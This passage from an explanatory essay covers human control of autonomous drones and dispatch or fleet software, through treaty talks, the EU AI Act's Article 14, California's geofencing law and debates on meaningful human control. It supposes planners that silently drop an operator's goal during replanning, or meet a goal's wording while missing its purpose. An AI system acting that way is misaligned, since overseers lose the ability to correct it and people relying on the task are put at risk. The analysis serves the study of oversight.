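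On a test range, the organisers may have placed every object inside the line, so the drone's choice could be narrow and its mistakes harmless. In combat, people and vehicles can enter the area after the operator last looked. The same map would then be much weaker evidence that anyone had agreed to the strike.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an earlier case in Ukraine, about two years before, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Whoever selected the area did make a decision, but it covered everyone who might be there, including people they had never seen.

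### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The convention's review conference, in the week of 16 November 2026, was due to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

The draft rules had become weaker by then. UNN's *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, said in September that the draft no longer required a person to check each target before a strike. Its title attributes the change to the United States and Russia. That requirement was probably the most important one for goal-based control. Without it, an operator who had approved "any radar truck in the area" might no longer have to confirm each truck.

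The existing law of war applies in any case. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The second duty continues after the attack is approved, so it is especially relevant to a group of drones that can fly for an hour. But it is unclear how a mistake would become "apparent" if the drones are out of radio contact and nobody is looking at their pictures. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and therefore needs new rules for cases like this.

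### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts military systems. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" civilian systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It does not apply directly to drones, which come mainly under aviation law, but it does apply to software that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. A program that sent out rescue teams to look for the walker would therefore probably be covered.

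The people who oversee such a system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

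These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments made in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as dispatch software, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products.

The list is easier to apply to a system that produces one recommendation at a time, such as which ambulance to send, than to a planner that changes the whole schedule every ten seconds. Reversing the planner's latest output may only restore a plan that no longer fits, and the teams that acted on that output will already have moved. "A safe state" is also difficult to define for a group. If the software halts while two ambulances are on their way to an accident, they should presumably keep driving.

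Article 14 does not generally require operators to approve actions in advance. An operator on the loop could meet its conditions if the display shows enough information and the stop control works. The article also sets requirements for design. A provider can tell operators about automation bias, but this does not necessarily prevent it.

### Orders from outside the company

Assembly Bill 1777, which California passed in 2024, lets emergency response officials send an "emergency geofencing message" to a company that runs driverless cars. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its whole fleet to leave or avoid the marked area. The rule took effect in July 2026.

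The message is a system-level command, so a fire chief can send it without knowing which cars are near a burning building or telling each one where to turn. "Leave" is a goal for the cars already inside the area, while "avoid" is a constraint on every route the company's software plans from then on. The company also has to make its planner accept a limit from an official who is not the fleet's usual operator and may never have seen its interface.

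The company has two minutes to direct the fleet, but clearing the street may take longer. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time, so it could enter the area after the official sends the message but before the company passes it on. Cars already inside may have to either drive out past fire hoses or stay where they are. Ordering them all to leave could make the situation worse if the only exit is the road the fire engines are using.

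The command can also conflict with a passenger's goal. If a passenger has asked to go to a hospital inside the closed area, the car should tell them it can't reach the hospital and let them choose somewhere else to get out. It must not look for another way in, as it would for a traffic delay. The planner therefore has to record who set each goal and whose command takes precedence.

### Is approving a goal enough?

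Fink and Westlake (2026, *NATO Drones*), who develop swarm software at Swarmer, argue that an operator can keep the required control over a swarm. In the arrangement they describe, the operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack, while software picks the drone best placed to do it. Swarmer reports more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine. That number is good evidence that armed forces find the arrangement useful, but it doesn't show how often operators caught a mistake.

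Their example is also favourable because the operator sees the target before deciding. Fink and Westlake acknowledge that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence once drones enter contested airspace and communications begin to fail. Control then depends on what the operator knew and entered beforehand.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue more generally that meaningful human control has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. It must also be possible to trace its actions to at least one person who understands what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires someone to approve each action.

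On this view, approving the bridge watch could amount to meaningful control if the planner responded to the reason for the watch, which is to see the walker. A planner that kept an aircraft within 200 metres of the bridge while its camera pointed elsewhere would follow the wording of the goal but fail the first condition. The standard is more demanding than it first appears, because most planners receive goals and weights but not the reasons behind them.

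Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, wants a person to make the lethal decision itself, at least in close ground combat. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

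The case is better evidence that human control provides accountability than that it improves accuracy. Ramos had experienced soldiers and several sources of information and still made the wrong call, and now thinks software might have flagged contradictions between those sources. But a person understood the decision, had the authority to refuse and could answer for it. An operator who approves an area and later learns what the drones found there would have a much weaker claim to have made the decision.

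#### Oversight that fails

A broader objection to rules requiring human oversight is that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the rules expect. Ben Green reached this conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) after surveying 41 such policies. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed software seem acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility when it goes wrong.

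Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person left with the blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. The valley operator could easily end up in this position. If the walker crossed the unwatched bridge, an inquiry would find the operator's name on the priority setting that caused the planner to abandon the bridge.

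Green's survey concerned government decisions, such as those based on predictions about individuals, so its findings may not apply to supervising vehicles. The best operators in the OPS-USERS experiments improved on the planner's search, but this is little evidence of whether they would catch a dangerous plan.

Green also does not propose removing the operator, so the reply that this would be worse does not address his proposal. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm, and he wants the public to be able to review their case. This would move the burden from the operator to the institution that buys the system.

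Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, Directive 3000.09 requires officials to verify that its interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. This is a stronger requirement than having an operator present, but without an agreed test of supervision, its value depends on how realistic the demonstration is.

### Replanning after approval

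None of these rules clearly specifies when a change of plan needs a new decision from the operator. Directive 3000.09 comes closest, because it requires a weapon to stop or request the operator's input if it can't keep an attack within the operator's intentions. But software can compare a plan only with intentions that somebody has recorded. If the operator keeps one drone back to watch for civilians without entering this as a limit, the planning software may treat that drone as spare.

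Article 14 gives the overseer power to reverse a decision but does not expressly require the system to report that it has dropped a goal. The duty to help people detect anomalies may not cover this either, since the planner was built to drop lower-ranked goals when resources run short. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. An investigator could use these to find out when the bridge watch ended, but by then it would be too late for the operator to restore it.

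California's rule does more than the others to keep a command in force when the system replans, because "avoid" applies to later routes as well as the current one. It works partly because the command is simple. A program can check whether a route enters an area much more easily than it can check whether a search still serves its purpose.

Suppose the valley's rescue service uses dispatch software that meets every condition in Article 14. At 14:30 the software reassigns the team watching the bridge. The operator could have understood the change, overridden it or stopped the system, but the software was not explicitly required to request approval first. The rescue service would have to write that requirement into its contract with the supplier and list the goals it covers.
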